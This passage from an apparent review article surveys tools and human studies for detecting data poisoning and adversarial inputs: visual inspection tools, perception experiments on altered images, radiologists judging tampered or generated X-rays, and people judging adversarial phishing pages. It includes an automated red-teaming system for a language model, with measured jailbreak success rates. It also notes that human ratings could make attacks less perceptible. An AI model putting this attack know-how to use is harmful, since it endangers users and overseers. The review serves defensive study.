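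The calculation also becomes slow on larger datasets. Calculating the minimum costs for 400 records took about 15 minutes. The full collection of digits has 60,000 images, 150 times as many, so the calculation would take 37.5 hours if each simulated attack took no longer than before. But training takes longer on more data, and if training time grows in proportion to the number of records, the calculation would take about 234 days. This is a rough estimate for a very simple classifier, and a large neural network would take far longer to retrain.

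The displays can also become crowded. Ma and colleagues report that points in the scatterplot may overlap when there are more than a thousand, and that the neighbour graph supports up to 100 records. They suggest letting the user zoom in, filtering out less important records, and calculating costs for only a sample. Sampling is reasonable for finding weak points but riskier for finding poison, because a small sample may contain no poisoned records.

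### Newer displays of poisoning

Tools since 2024 have extended this approach to other kinds of data. *Visualizing the Shadows* (2024) deals with federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their model updates. The person running the project can't read the training records, so the tool plots each participant's updates as points in three dimensions, round by round. The user can find the round in which the model's performance began to deteriorate. As with the tool by Ma and colleagues, however, the user knows from the start who the attackers are.

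GraphLeak, an open-source web tool, displays a dataset as a network of linked points and lets the user compare clean and poisoned versions. Its developer, a security engineer, introduced it in *Poison in the Wires* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas conference. She wanted to help non-specialists understand poisoning, but in her summary of the talk she mentions no test of whether they could detect poisoned data. In an earlier talk at the Insomni'hack conference, *Good Models Gone Bad*, she proposed using Gephi, a program for drawing networks, both to identify poisoning and to understand it.

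Lukianov, Drobyshevskiy and Sazonov (2026), in *Framework GNN-AID*, present a broader toolkit for graph neural networks, which learn from data made up of connected items. Developers can explore the data and design models in a web interface without writing code. An earlier description, *Framework GNN-AID* (2025), lists attacks, defences and methods for interpreting models among the toolkit's features. A toolkit like this would be convenient for an inspection experiment, because the same software could poison a dataset and show it to participants with the marks on poisoned records hidden.

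### A prototype that asks people to decide

In the card-sorting prototype by McCoppin and colleagues, users label each image "poisoned" or "benign". Each card shows the image with some accompanying data and an explanation map, which users can consult before deciding. A second model learns from these labels to detect poisoned images. It uses active learning, a method in which a program selects the examples that would be most useful for a person to label.

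This could reduce human inspection, since people would label a few thousand images and the detector would check the rest. But the detector might learn the users' mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cards show poisoned images, and a user correctly flags 6 of them but also flags 198 of the 990 clean ones. Only 6 of the 204 cards she flagged, about 3%, show poisoned images. A detector can cope with some wrong labels if the errors are random, but people probably flag clean images that look odd, so the detector might learn to flag odd images too.

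An attacker could also try to influence which images the program asks about. McCoppin and colleagues ask how to label data in a hostile setting without poisoning the model, but don't answer the question. They report no detection results for users or for the detector, so their paper doesn't show whether sorting cards works.

### People who steer the attacks

Two other tools from 2024 have the user direct simulated attacks to find a model's weaknesses, rather than look for poisoned records or other tampering. Both were meant to show that a person adds something to an automated process.

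*TA3* (Jin and Chen, 2024) applies an approach from software testing to decision trees, models that classify an image through a series of yes-or-no questions. Software has too many possible errors to search for them all, so testers use their knowledge to decide where to look. The attack in *TA3* alters one or more pixels of an input image. The user chooses the images, the number of pixels and the number of attacks, and can then follow the altered images through the tree to see where they take a wrong branch.

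Jin and Chen also propose finer measures of an attack's effect. The attack-breach rate counts every answer that changes, while the adversarial-impact rate counts only changes from right to wrong. If an attack on 100 images makes 15 correct answers wrong and accidentally corrects 5 mistakes, the breach rate is 20% and the impact rate is 15%. In their tests on one set of small photographs, the deepest tree looked considerably less vulnerable when they excluded the accidental corrections.

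Jin and Chen evaluated *TA3* by using it themselves on three image datasets, to test whether training settings affect a decision tree's resistance to attack and whether some classes are easier to attack than others. The tool drew the charts automatically, and they report no study with other users. The results give developers useful information about decision trees, but finding out what human steering contributes would require comparing it with an automated search given the same amount of time.

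Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did make a comparison of this kind for a language model in *AdversaFlow*. One model writes hostile prompts, a second answers them and a third scores the answers. The system then trains the first two on the results and repeats the process. Each round takes about an hour. The expert can change the mix of prompts, add new starting prompts and rewrite the answers used for training.

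Two security experts who had not helped design the system tried it. One looked at the results after 20 rounds and decided that the training had concentrated too much on malicious uses, such as help with crimes, while many of the worst remaining answers involved private or sensitive information, so he changed the mix. The other looked for prompts to which the model gave a safe answer in one round and a harmful answer in another. Each answer has a harm score from 0 to 5, and the tool ranks prompts by the total change in score between rounds, so scores of 0, 5 and 0 in successive rounds give a total of 10. He found answers that began with an apology but then only asked the user to rephrase the question, and rewrote them with a clearer reason for refusing.

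Deng and colleagues then tested the first expert's version on 384 prompts from a separate collection. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Version of the model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 87.2% |
| 20 automated rounds | 48.7% |
| 25 automated rounds | 48.4% |
| 25 rounds, with the expert's adjustments after round 20 | 44.3% |

The automated version had the same number of rounds, so extra training doesn't explain the expert's advantage. But the gap is only about 15 prompts, from a single training run of each kind, so it could be due to chance. The average harm scores were almost identical, at 0.145 for the automated version and 0.146 for the expert's.

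The expert had increased the share of prompts about sensitive information, but almost all the improvement came from prompts about discrimination and offensive content. The test contained only three prompts about sensitive information, and two of those three attacks still succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that the automated version had overfitted to malicious uses. If so, the expert may have helped mainly by reducing the share of prompts about them.

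## Experiments: whether people notice altered images

The tools in the case studies marked the attacked or poisoned items before the analyst saw them. In perception experiments, participants see unmarked images and say which ones they think are altered. How well they do depends heavily on what the attacker changed.

### Small changes to pixels

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) includes a survey of 330 people recruited online. Each participant saw 50 images of birds and said whether each one had been altered. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in copies altered at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels. Before starting, participants saw two originals, one paired with a copy at ε = 8 and the other with a copy at ε = 1, which showed them how hard the task could be.

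Participants flagged more than 80% of the images at ε = 8 and a majority at ε = 4, but did poorly at the lower levels. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that people almost always miss minimal changes. They write in their introduction that people detect attacks at "ε = 4.8" at "a semi-consistent rate", which is probably a misprint for "4, 8" because the survey had no 4.8 level.

Participants may have flagged images freely, since the set contained four altered images for every original. Redgrave and Czajka plot how often people flagged the originals but don't discuss this false-alarm rate. Guessing alone cannot explain the results, because it would give the same hit rate at every value of ε. Images at ε = 1 look almost identical to their originals, so participants probably flagged the originals about as rarely as they flagged those images. If so, the result at ε = 8 reflects a real ability to detect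 alterations.

An attacker often does not need an ε as high as 8. The table compares the survey results with the accuracy of two versions of a bird-classifying network under attack. One had ordinary training, and Redgrave and Czajka trained the other partly on attacked images to make it more robust.

| ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training | Survey participants |
|---|---|---|---|
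| 0 (no attack) | 76.9% | 63.3% | – |
| 1 | 0.05% | 50.1% | Missed almost all |
| 2 | 0% | 36.7% | Did poorly |
| 4 | 0.01% | 16.7% | Noticed a majority |
| 8 | 0% | 1.7% | Noticed over 80% |

The ordinary network fails almost completely under changes that people don't notice. Robust training forces the attacker to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice, so a robust model and a human inspector could each stop some attacks that the other misses. But the robust network still loses 13 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1, and it is less accurate on clean photographs.

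People detected a much smaller share of altered images in a test of a different attack. The attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) targets vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8, although the researchers had told them to look for alterations. They also mislabelled more of the clean images at ε = 8 than at ε = 16.

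In a second test, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, the average across the four attacks had to be about 50%. The figures therefore rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how often people would notice each one. The results show that attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in how visible they are.

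False alarms were common in a small quiz in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024). An image scaling attack hides a second picture that appears when a program resizes the image. About 57% of participants identified the three altered images, but 37% marked clean images as altered. The paper reports seven clean images in one place and four in another, so these figures deserve little weight.

### Changes to colour and content

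Some attackers ignore ε and change an image's colours, textures or content, hoping that the result still looks natural. In *SCOOTER*, 346 participants judged images from six such attacks, with at least 50 participants per attack. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

The researchers wanted to know whether the attacked images looked as real as the real ones. A standard statistical test is badly suited to this, because it looks for a difference between two averages. If it finds none, the reason may be that the images look alike or that the study had too few participants. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the attack. They calculated the gap

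Δ = average rating of real images − average rating of attacked images

and counted an attack as imperceptible only if the data ruled out both Δ < −0.2 and Δ > 0.2, each at the 5% significance level. They chose 0.2 by drawing random groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments, 50 million times for each attack. The average rating of the real images varied between groups, in one experiment from 0.75 to 1.11. A gap of up to 0.2 is therefore about what the choice of participants could produce by itself.

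None of the six attacks passed. The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

| Attack | Typical traces | Average rating, real | Average rating, attacked | Success against the target network | Attacked images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Greyish colouring | 0.92 | −1.06 | 14% | 89% |
| cAdv | Patches of colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 31% | 90% |
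| NCF | Strong colouring across the image | 1.03 | −1.69 | 92% | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Overly smooth textures, damaged text | 1.00 | −1.39 | 45% | 89% |
| AdvPP | Sharpened edges, deformed backgrounds | 0.59 | −0.52 | 8% | 29% |
| ACA | A new image that only vaguely resembles the original | 0.72 | −1.16 | 43% | 61% |

Even for AdvPP, the least visible attack, the gap was 1.11, more than five times the margin. Its average rating of −0.52 lies between the middle of the scale and "probably modified", so many AdvPP images may still have looked real to the people who rated them. AdvPP also seldom fooled the network, while NCF, which fooled it most often, had the lowest ratings.

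The target network was trained to resist small pixel changes. The researchers note that this may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes, and that the sample images in the original colour-attack papers look less heavily altered. Attacks on an unprotected network might therefore be harder to see.

Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also gave the real photographs lower ratings, and took about 23 minutes, while most of the others took 18 or 19. The researchers think these participants had to examine every image more carefully. Subtle attacks therefore slow inspectors down and make them doubt genuine images.

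The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts images. It rated one image at a time and gave 96% of the real photographs a positive rating. It flagged between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks, but did much worse on ACA and AdvPP. People were better at noticing AdvPP, the subtlest attack, giving its images an average rating of −0.52, compared with +0.50 from GPT-4o. Rating nearly 3,000 images with GPT-4o costs about $5, while the researchers put the cost of a study with 50 participants at £215. GPT-4o could screen out obvious alterations, but a person would still need to check the images it passed, though newer models may do better.

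### Pixel distance and what people see

People missed most of the smallest changes in the bird survey but noticed all six attacks in *SCOOTER*, because the attacks altered the images in different ways. Changing each pixel by one or two levels leaves shapes and colours almost as they were, so a viewer without the original has little evidence of the change. When an attack turns a lizard red or garbles the text in a photograph, the viewer can compare the picture with what she knows about lizards and writing.

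It would be convenient if ε marked the boundary between visible and invisible changes. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any measure of this type could do so. The p-norm of a change from an original image x₀ to an altered image x is

‖x − x₀‖ₚ = (Σ|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where the sum runs over every colour value of every pixel. The larger p is, the more the biggest changes dominate, and at p = ∞ only the single biggest change counts. That is the measure that ε usually limits.

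Participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration one step at a time. They stopped when they could just notice a difference. Sen and colleagues kept the results of 42 of their 68 participants, excluding those who missed sudden, obvious changes in test trials.

If an alteration changes s colour values by a levels each, its p-norm is a × s^(1/p). Two alterations that change the same number of values therefore have equal p-norms only when a is equal, whatever p is. So if people judged by any p-norm, they would notice both alterations at the same value of a.

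How strong an alteration had to be before participants noticed it depended on which values it changed. When it changed 288 red values scattered across the cat photograph, the median participant noticed it at a strength of 62 levels. When the 288 red values were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37, probably because people look at eyes first. On the panda, participants noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels at 31 levels, but changes to the red values of 288 pixels only at 57.5.

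The largest change to any one value was no better at predicting whether people would notice an alteration. In the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a small altered rectangle at 35 levels and a much larger one at 12. A typical viewer would therefore miss a 20-level change to the small rectangle but notice the same change to the large one. Altering more pixels can also make a change harder to see, though. In the panda photograph, participants noticed an altered rectangle at an average of 6.5 levels but an alteration to the whole image only at 9.9, perhaps because the rectangle had a visible edge.

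Sen and colleagues tried three alternatives: the overall difference between two images' colour values, a standard index of structural similarity, and the distance between the images' representations inside a neural network. None matched the participants' judgements. Of all the measures, the p-norm with p = 3 came closest, but it still varied considerably.

*SCOOTER* also ranked its six attacks with automatic measures of image quality. This ranking put NCF first and was almost the reverse of the human one. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, includes alterations at ε = 8, 16 and 32. It reports the measured distortion at each level but does not call any of the images imperceptible, because a low measured distortion does not show that people can't see it.

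Participants in the experiment by Sen and colleagues could always return to the original and knew that each photograph was about to change, so their detection thresholds are probably lower than an inspector's. These thresholds come from only three photographs and should not be treated as general limits of human vision, but they are enough to refute a rule that would have to hold for every image.

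### Influence without noticing

An alteration that nobody notices could still affect what people think they see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They showed 38 people each photograph for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. In each session, participants chose between the same two answers, such as cat or dog.

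Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that ten neural networks would choose the wrong answer. People also made more mistakes on these photographs than on the originals. To check that the alterations weren't simply spoiling the pictures, the researchers added the same pattern of changes upside down, which hardly affected the networks they used for testing. People made more mistakes when the pattern was the right way up. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the class the attack was aimed at more than half the time.

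This is evidence that the alterations influenced people, but not that people failed to notice them. The experiment used ε = 32 to make the alterations more likely to work on people, and ε = 40 in the condition with no right answer. People can notice changes of this size on a screen. With unlimited time, they could generally still name the object. The time limit also makes the experiment a poor model of inspection, because an inspector can usually look for longer than a fifteenth of a second.

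In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes. They altered two copies of the same photograph in different ways. For example, they might make a network slightly more likely to classify a vase as a cat in one copy and as a truck in the other. Participants saw both copies side by side for as long as they liked and had to say which was more like a cat. They chose the copy altered towards the class in the question more often than chance. Summaries often say that participants chose the altered image, but both images were altered.

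When the alteration was small (ε = 2), participants chose the copy altered toward the class in the question in 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations did so in 85.3% of cases. The effect on people grew with ε and averaged about six points above chance over the four levels from 2 to 16. Other pairs of classes gave similar results. About 390 people took part in this version of the experiment. Participants can't simply have been choosing the more distorted copy, because their answers for the same pair of images differed depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks.

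Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. An inspector could not use such a faint signal on her own. If 101 people chose independently, each with a 52% chance of being right, their majority vote would be right only about two-thirds of the time. The voters would also need a second copy of the photograph with a different alteration, which an inspector doesn't have. When participants classified single images, they made relatively few mistakes, even at ε = 16.

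### When people seem to agree with a network

Zhou and Firestone (2019) argue in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify even adversarial images, and that people might help defend against attacks. Many of their images were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that look like abstract designs or television static but that a network confidently labels as an object.

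Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data. In one experiment, participants chose one of 48 labels for each of 48 images. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the network if they picked its label at least twice, plus half of those who picked it exactly once. By this count about 90% of participants agreed, but random guessing would produce 45% agreement. On average, people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images. This is well above the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on even half the images.

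Dujmović and colleagues then varied the answer options for ten images. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also fitted what people could see, agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. For example, the network labels an image containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the fitting alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. In another experiment, participants matched static-like images to the network's labels no better than chance.

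People were probably guessing from a colour or a shape, and the answers they could choose from determined how often they were right. An inspector who tries to imagine what confused a network is likely to guess in the same way, as the expert in the AEVis case study may have done when he found a monkey's face in the corner of a panda photograph. This criticism applies less to the Google DeepMind result, because the researchers compared answers to different questions about the same pair of images. But that effect is also small and depends on a forced choice.

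### What participants had that inspectors lack

In all the detection experiments, participants knew they were looking for altered images. Half the images in *SCOOTER* and four-fifths in the bird survey were altered, far more than an inspector would normally see. Both conditions encourage people to look hard and to answer "altered" readily. Because real attacks are rare, an image flagged in practice would also be less likely to be altered than one flagged in these tests.

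*SCOOTER* also screened its participants, who had to pass a colour-vision test and then pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people recruited for the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs, and 74 completed the study successfully. Screening makes sense for judging whether an attack is invisible, since inattentive people would make every attack look harder to notice than it is. But the results probably overestimate how well ordinary staff would do.

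*SCOOTER* excluded photographs with obvious modifications from its clean images and taught participants that filters and recolouring count as modifying an image. Outside the laboratory, people crop, filter and retouch photographs for harmless reasons, so an inspector who flagged every edited picture would usually be wrong to suspect an attack. These experiments did not require participants to tell harmless edits from attacks.

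The task was also simple, with one question per image and no other work to do. *SCOOTER* participants spent roughly six to eight seconds on each image. At six seconds, checking 100,000 training images would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, without allowing for fatigue. The photographs mostly showed familiar things such as animals and vehicles, so anyone could judge whether something looked odd. Most people couldn't do the same for a chest X-ray, though a radiologist could.

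Few experiments cover the opposite kind of attack, in which a large change to the input leaves a model's answer the same when it ought to change. People would presumably notice many of these changes. However, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which deals with this kind of attack, points out that earlier studies of human perception had not tested them.

The attackers in these studies didn't adjust their images based on what inspectors noticed. A real attacker could show altered images to a few people and use only the ones that looked unaltered to them. *SCOOTER* provides more than 34,000 human ratings and suggests using them to build an automatic measure of how modified an image looks to people. According to the paper, such a measure should help make adversarial examples less perceptible.

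## Reader studies: what specialist knowledge adds

Most of the perception experiments used familiar pictures that anyone could judge. Specialists can bring two kinds of knowledge to inspection. One is knowledge of the subject, meaning what a genuine item looks like, such as a tumour on an X-ray or a bank's login page. The other is knowledge of traces, meaning what tampering looks like, such as the smooth texture of a generated image or the tricks fraudsters use to get past a filter. An experienced radiologist may have only the first kind.

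Studies of radiologists and of people judging fake websites suggest that subject knowledge alone adds little, and that familiarity with genuine examples can make people overconfident. Knowledge of attacks helps slightly more but is hard to teach. The two radiology studies had no lay readers, so they can only compare more experienced radiologists with less experienced ones.

### Mammograms with cancers added or removed

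Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained a network to tell mammograms with cancer from those without. They also built generators that make a cancer-free mammogram look cancerous by adding something that looks like a tumour, or make a cancerous one look cancer-free by removing the real tumour.

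They chose this kind of attack because they thought a radiologist would easily catch the usual kind, in which the attacker changes every pixel by an invisible amount. The tumour is still there to see, so a verdict of "no cancer" will look wrong. The radiologist can then overrule the model, which protects the patient, but may not realise there was an attack, because the model was often wrong without one. On unaltered test images, it missed 30 of 74 cancers and raised false alarms on 45 of 364 healthy images.

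The attack made the model misclassify 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images that it had originally classified correctly. The model misclassified 42 of the 44 images from which the attack removed a cancer, and 209 of the 319 to which the attack added one.

Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then tried to spot the altered images. They labelled each image real, not real or unsure, and were not asked for a diagnosis. The researchers had shrunk all the images, so the radiologists first got used to them by viewing 100 mammograms that they knew were real. They then saw another 100 real images without being told what they were, followed by 436 images, half of them altered. Next, they trained on 100 examples that each showed an original, its altered copy and the difference between the two, with no explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half altered. The false-alarm rates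 in the table include the few real images that they marked "unsure".

| Experience | Hit rate before training | False-alarm rate before training | Hit rate after training | False-alarm rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

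Before the training, the newest radiologist caught more altered images than the one with 12 years of experience, but she also flagged 39% of the real images, so she was hardly better than guessing. The more experienced radiologist flagged almost no real images.

The radiologist who was by far the best at spotting altered images had seven years of experience, while the most experienced radiologist caught only 29% of them. Zhou and colleagues found no link between hit rates and years of practice, although with five readers only a very strong link would show up.

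They also conclude that the training helped everyone but the newest radiologist to recognise altered images, with little or no increase in false alarms. The table supports this for only one of them, the radiologist with 12 years' experience. The one with 13 years caught 14 points more of the altered images but flagged 16 points more of the real ones, so she was flagging more images overall, not telling the two kinds apart better. The one with 14 years caught no more altered images but flagged more real ones, and the one with seven years did not change. After training, the newest radiologist flagged a larger share of the real images than of the altered ones.

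Seeing altered images during the test may have taught the radiologists more. When they viewed 100 unlabelled real mammograms before seeing any altered ones, three of the five failed to recognise at least 40% as real. One of the three, who had seven years' experience, then accepted 94% of the real images in the mixed set. Zhou and colleagues think the altered images helped by giving the readers something to compare the real ones with. If so, she learned to recognise traces of alteration by looking at the images, without being told which were altered.

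Taking longer didn't help. The radiologist with seven years of experience spent 51 minutes on the first mixed set, about seven seconds per image, while the least experienced spent 136 minutes and did much worse.

The two most experienced radiologists repeated the test with smaller images (1,024 by 832 pixels instead of 1,728 by 1,408), and both were better at telling the two kinds of image apart, though the second only slightly. The first radiologist's hit rate rose from 29% to 61%, with almost the same false-alarm rate. The second's hit rate fell from 51% to 31%, but her false-alarm rate fell further, from 35% to 8%. The smaller altered images fooled the diagnostic model in 69.4% of cases, about as often as the larger ones. Images from generators that work well at high resolution may therefore be harder for people to detect without being any worse at fooling a model.

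The radiologists saw only the images. In a hospital, they could also check earlier scans and clinical notes, and a tumour that had vanished without treatment since last year's scan would be suspicious. The study did not test this use of specialist knowledge.

### Chest X-rays from image generators

Image generators have improved greatly since 2021, and anyone can now use them by typing a description. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested whether radiologists could tell generated chest X-rays from real ones. They started with 320 real X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. For each one, they gave the patient's age, sex and findings to two general-purpose generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Each generator made one X-ray from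 the text alone and another from the text plus a normal X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age.

Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience each judged all 1,600 images (320 real and 1,280 generated), one at a time. They saw the patient's details and the main finding beside each image and did not know how many images were real. Together they flagged 45.0% of the generated images and 7.6% of the real ones. They flagged 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray.

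Four-fifths of the images were generated, so a radiologist who called everything generated would have been right 80% of the time. The four radiologists were right in 54.5% of their judgements. They probably assumed that most of the images were real, as the images they see at work would be.

In the next stage, each radiologist saw the generated images that they had missed in the first stage and that were based on a real X-ray. Each image appeared beside the real diseased X-ray whose findings it was meant to match, and the radiologist had to say which of the two was generated. Guessing would be right half the time. The number of images each radiologist saw in this stage also gives their hit rate in the first stage.

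| Experience | Flagged when shown alone | Picked out of a pair, after missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 278 of 640 (43%) | 354 of 362 (98%) |
| 16 years | 193 of 640 (30%) | 411 of 447 (92%) |
| 13 years | 324 of 640 (51%) | 223 of 316 (71%) |
| 4 years | 75 of 640 (12%) | 391 of 565 (69%) |

With single images, the radiologists' ranking does not follow experience, except that the least experienced caught the fewest. Part of the difference may come from how readily each of them said "generated". That doesn't matter with pairs, where the ranking follows experience exactly. Four people ranked at random would line up this way one time in 24, so the result is suggestive but not strong evidence. The radiologists also saw different pairs. The one with four years' experience had missed the most images, including many that a colleague had caught, so that radiologist's pairs were probably easier,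 and the real gap may be larger than the table shows.

If the pattern is real, subject knowledge helps most when inspectors have something to compare. An experienced radiologist may notice that the texture of one lung is wrong when a real lung is next to it, but not question it in a single picture. Inspectors rarely have such a pair, and Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of awareness, not of routine practice.

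The radiologists also disagreed about which images were generated. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for images made from text alone and 0.13 for those based on a real X-ray. Using several readers could catch more generated images, since one might notice what another misses, but it would also produce more false alarms. If the four readers' answers were independent, at least one would flag about 83% of the generated images based on a real X-ray. If each reader also flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays, at least one would flag 27% of them.

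Radiologists have more to detect in a wholly generated image than in a slightly altered one. A generator that makes a chest X-ray from a text description has to produce every rib, the outline of the heart and the grain of the image, and a radiologist can find a mistake in any of them. When the pixels of a real X-ray change by only one or two levels, the anatomy is still real, so knowing anatomy doesn't help the radiologist find the change. Images generated from a real X-ray fall between these cases because the generator can keep most of the original, and their detection rate was lower than for images generated from text. The altered mammograms resemble this middle case. Neither study tested whether radiologists can see the tiny changes that fool a network, so their results should not be used to predict it.

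Wang and colleagues also consider a different threat from attacks on diagnostic models. They worry about people who fabricate an illness for an insurance claim, and about unlabelled generated images entering research collections, which would contaminate training data even if nobody meant to poison it. They doubt that visual inspection is an adequate safeguard, and recommend recording where each image came from, with tools such as digital signatures and transfer logs. These would reveal a small alteration as well as a wholly generated image, provided that someone signed the original before the tampering.

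### Fake login pages

Phishing pages imitate a known company's website to steal passwords or card details. Most people have seen the genuine sites and so have some subject knowledge, and the question is whether knowing more helps. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies with 235 people each. Participants were told that the study was about phishing, so the results probably overstate how well people spot these pages when they are not on their guard.

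Each participant rated 15 screenshots from 15 brands, seven of them genuine. In one study, the remaining eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the second, they were adversarial pages, which had got past a machine-learning detector. The researchers had altered four of these to fool their own detector, which catches 98% of ordinary phishing pages. Real criminals made the other four, which had fooled a commercial detector. These came from a set of 100 such pages that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) published with *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

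| Type of phishing page | Share that participants recognised |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| Altered: spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Altered: password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Altered: small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered: new background image | 50% |
| Made by real criminals to fool a detector | 63% |

Participants accepted 86% to 88% of the genuine pages, so they were not calling everything phishing. Overall, they recognised 62% of adversarial pages and 51% of ordinary phishing pages, but among the laboratory pages the whole difference came from spelling mistakes. The other three alterations had no measurable effect. An attacker can therefore add a background image to get past the detector without measurably reducing the number of people the page deceives.

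The participants' comments show that people can recognise a phishing page without noticing how it was altered. When the page had spelling mistakes, 69 of the 93 comments that Yuan and colleagues analysed mentioned them. Far fewer comments mentioned the visible password (11 of 137), the added images (8 of 61) or the new background (3 of 89). People who correctly called these pages phishing usually gave some other reason, such as a company asking for a login where it normally wouldn't. Across all the pages that participants considered phishing, the most common reasons were the text (38%), the layout (23%) and what the page asked the user to do (23%). Only 9% mentioned images.

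Participants needed less evidence to call a page genuine than to call it fake. Nearly half of the comments on pages they trusted cited no specific feature, only an impression that the page looked right. Some gave bad reasons, such as the brand's good reputation, which phishers exploit.

Knowing the brand well did not help. People who visited a company's website at least sometimes were slightly less likely to judge its pages correctly than people who rarely did. The difference was about four percentage points for a page that half of people judge correctly. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. One participant, who had checked a bank account just before the study, wrote of a fake page imitating that bank's site, "I can assure you this is legitimately legit". Even regular customers have probably never studied their bank's login page.

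Participants who said they knew about phishing were right 3.6 percentage points more often, which is about half a page out of 15. Knowledge of computers or of security in general made no clear difference, and neither did age, gender, education or the time spent. In this study, knowing what traces to look for therefore helped more than knowing the subject, but the effect was small and participants' knowledge was self-reported.

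An earlier experiment tried to find out how people judge phishing pages when they suspect nothing. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, advertised a survey about "website content perception" and showed 126 people 20 screenshots, 18 of them phishing pages from a security company's files. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4. In a trial run with colleagues, nobody expected phishing pages, and some were embarrassed to have missed them.

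People who were heavily involved with computers, at work or as a hobby, were a little more sceptical than the rest (averaging 3.98 against 4.27). The two groups hardly differed on the first four phishing pages, which were among the hardest to recognise, but on the last ten the experts averaged 3.65 and the others 4.10. The researchers had put the crudest fakes at the end, so the experts may have grown suspicious as they went along or noticed obvious mistakes sooner. Their expertise did not help them with good fakes that they had no reason to doubt.

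Familiarity with the brand again went with slightly more trust (4.14 against 3.96). But knowing the brand helped when a fake was bad enough. Several participants rejected one Netflix page because its logo was years out of date, which only someone who knew the current logo could notice.

The experiment's results are hard to interpret. Participants could agree that a screenshot showed a popular brand just because the brand's name was on it. Only two of the 20 pages were genuine, too few to tell whether the experts were better at separating real from fake or only more suspicious. Yuan and colleagues also object that participants who don't know what they are judging may give unreliable answers. Telling them creates the opposite problem, and no design avoids both.

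### Analysts who check what a detector cannot classify

Professional analysts should have both kinds of knowledge, since they know the brands and see fakes every day. The security company that supplied the pages to Draganovic and colleagues uses a detector that compares each page with the websites of known brands. The detector passes pages that are identical to a genuine one or resemble no brand, and it classifies close imitations as phishing. Pages in between go into a queue for analysts to judge, and the company uses their decisions to improve the detector.

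Apruzzese and colleagues report that one company's phishing detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages in July 2022. An analyst spending one minute on each would need 150 hours, close to a month's work. Most of the phishing pages among them had not been designed to beat the detector in any sophisticated way, but looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks, such as the blurring and cropping that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Apruzzese's team also searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case of an attacker who had calculated an adversarial example, though they admit that this doesn't prove there were none.

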